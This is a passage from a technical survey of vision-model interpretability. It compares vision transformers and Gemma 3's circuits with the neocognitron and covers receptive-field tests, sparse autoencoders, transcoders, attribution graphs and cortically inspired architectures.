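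The two groups differ in where they are active. In B/16, the unstable features were about 50 times as active on outlier tokens as on ordinary ones, while the stable features were three times as active on ordinary tokens as on outliers. To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues removed it from the patch tokens and trained new linear models on what was left. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures classified correctly and, for segmentation (labelling every pixel), the percentage overlap with the correct regions.

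| Model and task | All features | Unstable removed | Stable removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, classification | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| L/14, classification | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| L/14 at 336 pixels, classification | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| B/16, segmentation | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| L/14, segmentation | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| L/14 at 336 pixels, segmentation | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Segmentation requires identifying what is where, and removing the stable features made it much worse in all three models. The effect on classification was less consistent. In the 336-pixel model, removing the stable features improved accuracy more than removing the unstable ones did. Ro and colleagues suggest that larger models or higher resolutions make the unstable features more useful for classification. They also found that the stable features in this model are unusually active on outlier tokens, possibly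 because many of them respond to plain background. The division between local and global features is therefore less clear in this model.

The stable group is two to six times larger than the unstable one, so removing it takes away more information of every kind. Removing a random group of the same size would be a useful control. The newly trained linear models show what information remains in the tokens, which may differ from what CLIP uses.

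A more basic problem is that the shift changes two things at once. Every shared patch gets a new position code, and 27 of the 196 patches in B/16 are replaced by others at the opposite edges. If a feature's activation changes, either could be the cause.

A stable score also doesn't prove that a feature depends on a small area. Suppose a feature responds to a dog's ear, but only if the rest of the dog is in the picture. Both crops contain nearly the whole dog, so the activation stays on the ear and the score is low, even though the feature relies on patches far from the ear. The score mainly measures whether the activation stays in place, although Ro and colleagues describe it as a measure of how widely a feature gathers evidence.

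### A procedure for finding a feature's receptive field

These tests have different weaknesses, so they work better together. The steps below apply to one feature in one layer of a vision encoder.

1. Collect images that activate the feature at different strengths. For each one, record the most active patch, its position in the grid and the token's norm. Analyse outlier tokens separately, and include the registers if the model has them. If the active patches lie in empty background while the pictures share a subject, the feature probably concerns the whole image. If they always lie at the same grid position whatever the picture shows, it may be responding to a position code.

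2. Mask everything except a square around the active patch, and widen the square from 1 by 1 patch to 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and so on. Record the smallest square that restores most of the activation, say 80%. Then do the reverse and cover only the square. A feature fails this test if its activation returns only when nearly the whole picture is visible, or if it survives when the square is covered. Plain grey is a risky mask, because uniform areas are where outlier tokens tend to form. Patches from unrelated photographs, or leaving the masked tokens out altogether, make good second versions.

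3. Shift the picture by one or more whole patches. The peak should move with the picture and keep its height. If it jumps elsewhere, the cause could be position or context, and two further runs can separate them. First, feed the encoder only the patches that both crops share, once with the position codes of each crop. Only position differs between these runs. Then go back to one full crop and replace just its border patches, so that only context differs. A peak that moves with the picture but changes height breaks the third commitment, the same detector at every position.

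4. Shift the picture by part of a patch, for example 4, 8 and 12 pixels when patches are 16 pixels wide. The response may pass gradually from one token to the next. If it vanishes at 8 pixels and returns at 16, the feature depends on how its pattern falls on the patch grid, like the corner feature described in the previous section.

5. Keep the square found in step 2 and place it in many different photographs. Then keep the original surroundings and replace the square. A local feature's activation follows the square. One that depends on context loses its activation in most new surroundings, or keeps it when the square is gone. Report the whole range of responses instead of the average, because a single strongly matching object elsewhere can draw attention away, as in the example with scores of 2 and 4.

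The table shows how four invented features might behave. Numbers are the highest activation on any patch, as a share of the original.

| Test | Edge | Dog's ear that needs a dog | Kind of scene, stored on an outlier token | Corner tied to the patch grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only 3 × 3 patches visible | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.95 |
| shift by one patch | 1, moves with the picture | 1, moves with the picture | 0.9, jumps elsewhere | 1, moves with the picture |
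| shift by half a patch | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9, jumps elsewhere | 0.1 |
| same 3 × 3 patches in other photographs | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.8 to 1 |

The one-patch shift distinguishes only the scene feature from the others. Masking distinguishes the edge feature from the dog's-ear feature. The ear feature's wide range in the last row comes from photographs that happen to contain a dog. Only the half-patch shift reveals the problem with the corner feature.

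Repeating step 2 for many features in every layer gives the closest equivalent to the neocognitron's sequence of 5, 9, 13 and 17 pixels. The spread within each layer matters as much as the average, because Fukushima's design has no layer with both very small and very large fields.

For the language model in Gemma 3, these steps need a shift of at least four patches, or 56 pixels. Each image token is the average of a 4 by 4 block of patch tokens, so a smaller shift would regroup the patches and change every average. Attention inside the language model can also widen a receptive field that was small in the encoder.

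## Tracing how features combine across layers and with language

The tests so far examine one feature at a time. The neocognitron's fifth commitment is that a person should be able to see from the weights how earlier features combine to form a later one. Interpretability researchers usually call such an arrangement a hierarchy, but they use the word for three different things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

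### Parts, categories and layers

In one kind of hierarchy, parts make up wholes, as wheels and windows make up a car. In another, general categories contain specific ones, so a sports car is a car and a car is a vehicle. People also call a network hierarchical simply because its layers run in order.

The neocognitron combines parts into wholes in the order of its layers, so researchers studying it don't have to separate part-whole structure from layer order. It has no hierarchy of categories, since its last layer has a cell for 2 and a cell for 3 but no cell for digits in general. In a transformer, part-whole structure, layer order and category hierarchy can occur separately, and each needs its own evidence.

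| Kind of hierarchy | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| parts and wholes | wheels and windows make up a car | removing the wheel feature weakens the car feature, and misplaced wheels activate it less |
| general and specific categories | a sports car is a car | the car feature is active whenever the sports-car feature is |
| order of layers | layer 3 feeds layer 20 | changing a feature in layer 3 changes one in layer 20 |

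Someone who looks only at which features are active together can easily mistake a part for a subcategory. When nearly all the wheels in a set of photographs are on cars, the car feature is active almost whenever the wheel feature is, just as it is almost whenever the sports-car feature is.

### What hierarchical autoencoders measure

SAEs that researchers call hierarchical mostly concern categories. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. They listed the ImageNet classes that activate each feature, then found the smallest category that contains them all in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. A feature's coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate it. One feature in layer 24 was active on seven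 bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies a category of 59 classes.

Coverage rose in later layers. In layer 36, 90 features were active on more than one class and covered their category completely, including features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. This is less than 1% of the SAE's 12,288 features, and small categories are easy to cover (ImageNet has only two kinds of whale). Still, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports substantially more high-coverage features from SAEs than from random projections. The rise with depth applies only to the class token, which starts out the same for every image and gets its information from the patches, so it does not show what information the patch tokens contain in early layers.

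Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used the word for an order from coarse to fine. Their Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each CLIP embedding several times, using its strongest feature, then its strongest 2, 4, 8 and so on. Training minimises the weighted sum of the errors:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat x_i\rVert^2$$

The smallest reconstructions have to capture as much as possible with very few features, which should push those features towards broad concepts. However, the method doesn't link particular fine features to particular coarse ones.

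The sparsity penalty makes it harder for an SAE to represent a hierarchy of categories. Suppose a layer represents "bird" by the direction (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes roosters from other birds by (0, 1), so a rooster gives (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1 to represent a rooster, which add 2 to the penalty, while an SAE with a feature for the combined direction needs only one activation of 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the bird feature then responds to every bird except roosters. Researchers call this feature absorption.

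Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tried to avoid absorption by changing how the SAE chooses its features. Their MP-SAE picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. This suits hierarchies in which general and specific concepts lie at right angles, like the bird and rooster directions above. On an artificial tree of 20 concepts, MP-SAE was the only one of four designs to recover the relations both within and between levels.

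MP-SAE did far worse on a real encoder. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on CLIP and other encoders. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active whenever the specific one was. For MP-SAE on CLIP, this procedure found no links. This is weaker evidence against MP-SAE than it seems, because MP-SAE subtracts each chosen direction, which makes similar features unlikely to be active together, and the procedure relies on features being active together. Grandien and colleagues did get a graph when they used a similarity measure instead, but the features it labelled general were not reliably more general than those it labelled specific.

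Most of the other SAEs produced only two levels. Zaigrajew and colleagues' design went deeper, but features became clearly more specific only between the top two levels. In one of its better examples, a bird feature leads to a chicken feature, which leads to features for roosters, hens and eggs. An egg is not a kind of chicken, so even this graph mixes categories with other relations. All these SAEs also describe a single layer at a time, so they cannot show whether a feature in an earlier layer helps to produce one in a later layer.

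### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Training SAEs on two successive layers gives two lists of features with a nonlinear MLP between them, so no fixed weight connects a feature in one list to a feature in the other. A transcoder avoids this problem. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce its own input.

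The MLP's nonlinear step then happens inside the transcoder's features, each of which sets negative values to zero. Only attention, normalisation and addition remain on the path from one feature to the next. Researchers run the model on one picture and prompt, then hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they took. With those fixed, every path is linear, and the contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

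$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=e_t^\top J\,d_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction $s$ adds to the residual stream, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ describes what happens to the stream between $s$ and $t$. The contributions to $t$ add up to its input before the threshold is applied. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as links, with extra points for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

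In an invented example, the residual stream has two numbers, and a "Mars" feature reads the direction (0.5, 1). All the features are on the same token with nothing between them, so $J$ has no effect.

| Earlier feature | Activation | Direction it adds | Weight to "Mars" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planet | 4 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| reddish surface | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| blue ocean | 0 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

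The "Mars" feature receives 4.2. The graph predicts that removing "planet" would lower this to 2.2, which is the kind of prediction the fifth commitment requires. The prediction is exact only if attention and normalisation stay fixed, and removing a feature from the real model may change both.

If the "Mars" feature is instead on a later text token that gives 25% of its attention to this image token, through a head that copies its input, the contributions shrink to 0.5 and 0.55. If another question raises the attention to 50%, they double. An attribution graph describes one picture with one prompt, unlike an S-cell's weights, which are the same for every image. The "blue ocean" feature has no link in this graph because it is inactive, but in a graph for a picture of Earth it would count against "Mars".

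### Circuits in Gemma 3 4B

Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers in Gemma 3's language model, with at most 48 features active per token. After pruning, a graph usually had fewer than 2,000 features, which people then grouped by hand. Building a graph takes about 20 minutes on one H100 processor, and collecting the example images needed to interpret its features takes about 20 hours.

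In the graphs examined, features that respond to both how a thing looks and what it means appear from about layer 20. Most features in earlier layers respond only to pictures or only to text. Simple content may be an exception, since the tokens of a picture showing an unfinished sum activated features for numerals in the lower layers.

Yang and colleagues' clearest circuit comes from a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". A general planet feature feeds more specific ones, which lead to a feature that combines the planet's appearance with its name. To test this, they suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and switched on those from the graph for a picture of Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to match Earth.

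The patch is good evidence that these features encode the planet's identity. It does not show how the model formed that representation, because replacing a Mars feature with an Earth feature would change the answer almost regardless of how the features arose. Yang and colleagues also ran their interventions on the version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the original might respond somewhat differently.

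The Mars circuit runs from a general category in earlier layers to a specific one in later layers. The description of the circuit includes no parts, such as a round outline or craters, that combine into a planet. Some links aren't hierarchical at all. The planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither.

The circuit for a six-fingered hand is more informative about parts. Gemma 3 answered that the hand had five fingers. Yang and colleagues found a direct route from the image tokens, through a feature for hands together with the number five, to the answer "5". A model that built its answer from parts would instead register each finger and then the total. They found no feature in the graph for six or for six objects, and the model rated "6" no higher than unrelated digits. Yet Gemma 3 has features for objects in groups of three, so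 some information about number reaches the language model.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder represents the sixth finger too weakly, or that the language model does not use that information. A linear model trained to predict the number of fingers from the encoder's output could help decide between these explanations. If it could distinguish five fingers from six on hands outside its training data, the problem would more likely lie in the language model.

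### What these circuits leave out

The tracing starts after the vision encoder, which is the biggest gap when comparing Gemma 3 with the neocognitron. An early layer of the language model is therefore not an early visual stage, and the encoder may have many edge detectors even if that layer has none. Yang and colleagues report more localised, fine-grained patterns in early layers and whole objects in later ones, but this describes what the language model does with finished visual features.

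They also could not reliably extract low-level features such as colours and patterns from the early layers, where they believe such features exist. Many of the transcoder features there were almost never active. So the part of the hierarchy that would correspond most closely to S-cells is missing from the graphs for two reasons.

Yang and colleagues often saw many visual features with almost the same meaning active at once. If three such near-duplicates each contribute 0.7 to a later feature, removing any one of them has a small effect, so someone testing them one at a time might dismiss all three. Grouping them solves this, but deciding which features belong together takes judgement. The near-duplicates may come from using a separate transcoder for each layer, because each transcoder can relearn a feature that persists in the residual stream.

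The labels are another weak point, because people infer a feature's meaning largely from the images that activate it most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* compared such labels in Gemma 3's vision encoder with labels obtained by switching each feature on over a blank picture. It examined the 300 features where the two kinds of label differed most in how well they matched the active regions. When the top images carried a heat map of the feature's activity, 125 features that responded to backgrounds were wrongly labeled as animals. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this to 23. The usual error rate is probably much lower, because these features were chosen as extreme cases.

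All the circuits come from one model. A second group has applied transcoders to the same model, but nobody yet knows how much would carry over to another VLM.

### Links that skip layers, and hallucinated answers

The second group, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), first compared transcoders with SAEs in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. They used each method to pick the ten image patches most important to a word in a caption, then removed those patches. In their examples, removing the patches picked with the transcoder lowered the word's probability more. They also paired images with questions that don't require an image, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the patches then made almost no difference, as it should.

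They then asked whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucinated answer. They took 150 of the model's answers to questions about images, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated, and measured five properties of each graph. The differences were small. In graphs for hallucinated answers, the strongest feature accounted for 5.3% of the total activation, compared with 5.0% for correct ones, and information travelled about 64 tokens instead of 70.

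A simple classifier using all five properties reached an AUC of 0.68. Given one hallucinated and one correct answer, it would rate the hallucinated one as more suspicious 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is modest, and part of it may be unrelated to vision. For instance, the distance between tokens depends on the lengths of the question and answer, so a classifier using only those lengths would be a useful comparison.

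In the same measurements, the average path had about 3.1 points on it but spanned 32 layers, so a typical link jumped roughly 15 layers. Tracing only the strongest links could exaggerate the length of these jumps, but they suggest that Gemma 3 makes heavy use of the residual stream to bypass intermediate layers. The neocognitron has no such shortcuts.

### Separate circuits for pictures and text

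In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how three VLMs, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, do the same task with a picture and with text. In one task, the model counted bananas either in an image or in a list of words. For each version of a task, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

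On average, the two sets had only 18% of their components in common. The overlap was almost zero for components that process the picture or the list, 12% for those that process the question, and 38% at the last token, where the model produces its answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the question-processing components in the picture circuit with those from the text circuit, the model could still answer with little loss. Replacing the components that process the picture with those that process the list worked no better than using random ones.

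They found a likely reason why the models did worse with pictures. Image tokens gradually come to resemble the matching text tokens, but mostly in later layers. The question's tokens pass through the same layers at the same time, so in layer 10 they can use only layer 10's version of the image tokens. By the time the image tokens look most like text, the question's tokens have already taken in the information they use from the picture. The neocognitron doesn't have this problem because each layer starts from the finished output of the one before.

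To test this, they copied image tokens from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the model again. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The same treatment usually helped less with text, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But they chose the best pair of layers for each case, which may make the gain look somewhat larger than it would with a fixed rule.

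Late convergence does not occur in every model, though. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well SAEs trained only on text could reconstruct image tokens. In Gemma models, image tokens came to fit the text features in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did so only when the researchers trained the connection from the vision encoder specifically to make them fit. The layer-20 result should therefore be treated as a finding about Gemma 3 until someone replicates it in other models.

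### How words affect visual features

The neocognitron's design, based on the visual cortex, does not let a sentence change how the network processes an image. The closest mechanism in Fukushima's work is in his 1987 extension of the network, where signals from the last layer strengthen the response to one object.

In Gemma 3, the effect of a prompt depends on whether it comes before or after the image. The vision encoder never receives the text. In the language model, a token can attend to earlier text but not to later text, so a question that follows the image cannot change the image tokens. It changes only what information later tokens take from them. If the question comes before the image, the image tokens can attend to it, and their features might depend on its words.

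One could measure how a preceding question affects image features by giving the model the same picture after two different questions and comparing each feature's activation on the same image tokens. To check the set-up, one could place the questions after the picture, where the difference should be zero. If a feature's activation depends strongly on the preceding question, any description of its preferred image is valid only for that question.

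Words can also shape visual features during training. One of the graphs that Grandien and colleagues built from CLIP has a general feature for "pool", which leads to features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These things look different, but English captions use the same word for them. A network trained only on images, like the neocognitron, would be unlikely to group them.

Some features respond to a concept in both forms. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described single "multimodal neurons" in CLIP that respond consistently to a concept across modalities. Later work on SAEs found fewer shared features than one might expect from this. Costa, Fel and colleagues gave each SAE feature a score based on its average activation on images and on captions:

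$$\text{modality score}=\frac{\text{average on images}}{\text{average on images}+\text{average on captions}}$$

A feature that averages 0.3 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.75. With standard SAEs trained on CLIP, most features scored close to 0 or 1, meaning they responded almost only to captions or almost only to images. MP-SAE produced many features in between, so the split depends at least partly on the SAE. An intermediate score shows only that a feature is active on both kinds of input. A feature that responds to dogs in images and weather in captions would get one too. Testing the feature on images paired with their own captions would show whether it responds to the same concept in both.

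Shared features may also be harder to interpret on images. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained a single SAE on image and text tokens from layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its MonoSemanticity score was 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images. The size of the gap means little because the scores are based on different kinds of input, but the examples also suggest that features are harder to interpret on images. For instance, a feature for a park bench was also active on the grass.

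### Models without a vision encoder

Some VLMs have no separate visual stage. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this approach from Fuyu and EVE, which showed that a language model can take image patches directly, to the paper's own model, NEO-ov. NEO-ov handles single images, several images and video in one network. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model described earlier also takes this approach.

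The neocognitron is a poor template for a model in which the same layers process pixels and words from the start. An MLP neuron in layer 2 might respond to slanted edges in a picture and to punctuation in a sentence, and a test that used only pictures would miss the response to punctuation.

In one respect, though, these models suit the comparison better than Gemma 3, because their early layers are early visual stages. An attribution graph could therefore run from patches of pixels to a word. If oriented edges, curves and object parts appeared in that order, and interventions confirmed the links between them, the graph would be the closest match yet to the neocognitron's plan.

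*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes two designs suitable for comparison. One uses a 27-layer SigLIP 2 encoder, and the other passes raw pixels through a single linear map with normalisation before and after it. Both use the same pictures and produce one token for every 32 by 32 pixels. Tracing features in both would show whether a language model without an encoder forms the features that an encoder would supply.

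### Models that name objects but fail simple visual tests

In 2024, leading VLMs that could recognise objects were still poor at lines and circles, which one might not expect if high-level features consist of low-level ones. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested four of them, including GPT-4o, on seven tasks with simple shapes. The models counted the intersections of two bent lines correctly in only about 41 to 76% of cases. They could count circles that were far apart, but not circles that overlapped.

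*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave VLMs tests that psychologists use for people with possible brain damage. The VLMs slightly outperformed healthy humans at recognising objects but did much worse on simple features and on the middle stages of vision, such as grouping parts into a shape.

Newer models still fail some tests of this kind. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 tasks that require looking around an image repeatedly, such as counting enclosed regions or following a path. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, is mixed. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found that it and five other leading models did well at recognition, fine discrimination and counting, but had more trouble with visual reasoning. *HumanSightBench*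 (2026), which also includes GPT-6 Astra, found that counting was the weakest ability, with scores from 4.6% to 27.5% across models.

The two benchmarks probably give different results for counting because they use different pictures. A few separate objects are much easier to count than many small or overlapping ones. So current models still have the weakness, but it appears less consistently, and a good overall score no longer predicts which simple tests a model will fail. On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra even did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour.

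A VLM's object features may depend on low-level features that the model cannot describe. The neocognitron shows how this can happen. Its digit cells depend entirely on line detectors, but its C-cells discard exact positions, and its only output is which digit cell is active. It could recognise a 4, but its output could not show whether two of the strokes touch. A VLM might likewise use lines to recognise a chair and then lose the details needed to count those lines.

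The details might also be present in the encoder but missing from the answer, as Gopinath and colleagues found with the angles of rotated photographs. In other tasks, the features may be adequate, but the model may have trouble keeping track of what it has already counted, which a network that only classifies doesn't have to do.

To find out whether object features depend on low-level ones, researchers would have to intervene in the vision encoder. They could remove line and curve features from its early layers and measure how well the model names objects and detects intersections, then repeat the test as a control by removing an equal number of other features of similar strength. If removing lines and curves harms both abilities more than the control does, object recognition depends on those features, even if the model counts intersections badly. If only intersection detection gets worse,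 the model probably recognises objects by other means, such as texture or colour.

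## Building cortical constraints into a model

A developer can force or encourage a model to have some of the neocognitron's properties during training, rather than search for them in a finished transformer. Researchers have tried this in several ways, but most wanted better accuracy or robustness, and few checked whether the model became easier to interpret.

### A fixed V1 at the front

In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues published VOneNet, a convolutional network whose first stage simulates V1 and stays fixed during training. In this stage, 256 channels behave like simple cells and 256 like complex cells. Each channel's Gabor filters have an orientation, stripe width and size drawn at random from distributions that physiologists had measured. The stage also adds noise that imitates the irregular firing of neurons, then passes its output to an ordinary trained network. *Alignment and Adversarial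 Robustness* (2025) summarises the original finding that VOneNet was more accurate on corrupted pictures, and on pictures altered on purpose to cause errors, without losing accuracy on clean ones.

Later tests were less favourable. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, trained versions without the noise on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel pictures in 200 classes. The V1 stage raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by a relative 10.3% for a ResNet18, but only 2.8% for a VGG16. Both networks lost a little accuracy on clean pictures. Ordinary design choices had a much larger effect than this loss. For example, sampling the picture more finely in the first layers had raised the plain ResNet18's accuracy from 50% to 59%. When Piper and colleagues put a simulated retina in front of the V1 stage, the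 relative gains on corrupted pictures rose to 18.1% for the ResNet18 and 20.7% for the VGG16.

*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the gain in robustness depends on how well the V1 stage matches real V1 neurons. A stage can also learn its filters first and then keep them fixed. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes networks built this way, in which one, two or three fixed stages, representing V1, V2 and V4, are followed by the remaining layers of AlexNet.

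Piper and colleagues did not measure readability. The filters in the V1 stage are readable without a test because its designers chose them. But the next layer is trained and mixes all 512 channels, and nothing encourages the layers after it to form readable features. Convolutional networks tend to learn Gabor filters in their first layer anyway, as InceptionV1 did, so the fixed stage guarantees readability where interpretability researchers needed the least help.

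### HMAX, old and new

HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999, is a closer relative of the neocognitron. Its S-units and C-units correspond to the neocognitron's S-cells and C-cells. However, a C-unit takes the largest response among its inputs, and it pools over sizes as well as positions. HMAX therefore has copies of a detector at several sizes, which Lindeberg recommends on theoretical grounds and the neocognitron lacks.

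The original model is far less accurate than deep networks. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) trained a linear classifier on its outputs for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The classifier got 13.7% right, 56.6 points below the paper's own ResNet. Pant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) note in *HMAX Strikes Back* that deep networks also fit recordings from the visual cortex better, although nobody designed them to.

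In *Beyond neural predictivity*, Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues modernised HMAX with learned filters, skip connections and training by backpropagation. They report ImageNet accuracy comparable to that of widely used convolutional networks, but the new model has 128.9 million parameters, compared with 61.1 million for AlexNet and 11.7 million for ResNet-18.

The new HMAX's advantage is in handling changes of size. Neurons in the monkey's V4 keep their preference for a certain curvature when a shape grows or shrinks. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much the responses of model units changed with size, where 0 means no change. The new HMAX scored 0.08, a vision transformer 0.16, AlexNet 0.61 and ResNet-18 0.75. Only the new HMAX had a distribution statistically indistinguishable from that of V4 neurons.

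The result may be due partly to training, not only to the wiring. Rodríguez and colleagues did not vary the size of the training pictures in the usual way, but they added a penalty for giving different outputs to two differently scaled copies of a picture. The copies ranged from 0.49 to 2 times the normal size, and the pictures in the ImageNet test ranged from 0.50 to 1.41 times. Training an HMAX without the penalty, or a ResNet with it, would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the wiring.

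Rodríguez and colleagues did not measure whether people can interpret the units, and modernising the neocognitron removed much of what made it readable. Each S-stage is now a stack of two to four blocks with positive and negative weights, so its units no longer store a single pattern. In the intermediate C-stages, a learned score that varies with the picture sets how much each size contributes, whereas the neocognitron's C-cells have fixed weights.

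### Attention that prefers nearby patches

Local attention can arise from training alone, but a developer can also build it in. Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, add a bonus to the attention score $s_{ij}$ that shrinks with distance:

$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+\alpha_i\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta x^2}{2\sigma_{x,i}^2}-\frac{\Delta y^2}{2\sigma_{y,i}^2}\right)$$

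Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between patches $i$ and $j$. The model computes the size of the bonus, $\alpha_i$, and its reach, $\sigma_{x,i}$ and $\sigma_{y,i}$, from the content of token $i$. The idea comes from engineering rather than physiology, but it addresses the neocognitron's second commitment, a bounded receptive field.

In the earlier two-patch example, a token's own patch scored 2 and got 12% of the attention, while a distant patch scored 4. Adding a bonus of 3 to the token's own patch, but not to the distant one, changes the scores to 5 and 4 and raises the own patch's share to 73%. But if the distant patch matches even better and scores 8, the token's own patch gets only 5%. The bonus makes local attention more likely but doesn't prevent attention to distant patches, so a researcher still has to measure each feature's receptive field.

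The change helped most with segmentation. In the smallest model, overlap with the correct regions on the ADE20K dataset rose from 17.3% to 23.5%. Only part of this gain came from locality, because Hajimiri and colleagues also changed the step before the classifier to give the patch tokens a stronger training signal. The locality bonus alone raised overlap to 19.0%, and the other change alone raised it to 21.6%. In the larger model, the two contributed about equally.

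The evidence on readability consists of example attention maps, which look more concentrated on relevant objects. Better segmentation suggests that patch tokens hold more usable information about their own part of the picture, but it is weak evidence about whether single features have one meaning.

### Attention with inhibition

Some cells in V1 are subject to push-pull inhibition, in which stimuli other than the preferred one actively suppress the response. van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, took this as the model for a new kind of attention. They compute the usual weights $a^+_{ij}$ from the scores, then a second set $a^-_{ij}$ from the same scores with their signs reversed, which gives the most weight to the worst matches. They subtract one from the other:

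$$\tilde a_{ij}=\max\big(a^+_{ij}-\alpha\,a^-_{ij},\ 10^{-10}\big)$$

The results are then rescaled to sum to one. With four patches and $\alpha=1$, this gives:

| Score | Usual weight | Reversed weight | Weight after inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | almost 0 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0.64 | almost 0 |

Inhibition can shut patches out almost completely, but the patches affected vary with the picture, so it does not create a fixed receptive field either. The analogy with V1 is also loose, because the subtraction changes only how much a token takes from each patch, and the final weights are still positive.

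van der Wal and colleagues measured how much of the model's attention fell on the labelled object. Among the most strongly attended areas, the share was over 25 percentage points higher than in an ordinary transformer. The model also relied somewhat less on backgrounds. For water birds pasted onto land, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. They suggest that the clearer maps point towards more interpretable inference, but they did not test individual features. A unit could attend only to the bird and still respond to several unrelated things about it.

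### A price on messages between patches

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, made the most direct attempt to train a more readable model. Attention is the only route by which one patch token can influence another, so Murphy charged the model for using it. Every attention head has to send its output through a noisy channel, and training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\beta\sum_{\text{heads, patches}}\mathrm{KL}$$

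where $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification error and $\beta$ the price. KL measures how far a message departs from a standard one that carries no information. For a message consisting of one number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

A message with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ is pure noise and incurs no penalty. One with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$ is more definite and incurs a penalty of 0.82 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

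The model was a small transformer with 36 heads, trained on ImageNet-100. All 36 heads sent messages at $\beta=0.01$, 14 did at $\beta=1$, four at $\beta=4$ and only one at $\beta=10$. The pictures that activated this last head suggested that its message to a patch indicates whether similar patches occur elsewhere in the image. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 patches and copied each to 4, 16 or 64 other places in its picture. More copies shifted the message further in the same direction. Training from two other random seeds also produced a head that seemed to respond to repetition.

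This model comes close to the second commitment in an unexpected way. Its single attention head is in the last of 12 layers, so before that layer each token depends almost entirely on its own patch. The receptive field then expands to the whole image in one step instead of growing gradually.

Murphy measured readability only for messages between patches. The MLPs within each patch are unrestricted and may have as much superposition as any others. The method also becomes less useful as accuracy improves. With no attention, the model classified 69.2% of pictures correctly by pooling evidence from separate patches, and letting patches exchange about one nat of information for every ten patches added only 1 to 2 percentage points. Models close to ordinary accuracy use many heads at once and, as Murphy acknowledges, remain hard to explain.

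### The cost in accuracy

The table gives the percentage of clean pictures that each model classified correctly.

| Constraint | Model and dataset | Without | With | Evidence on readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
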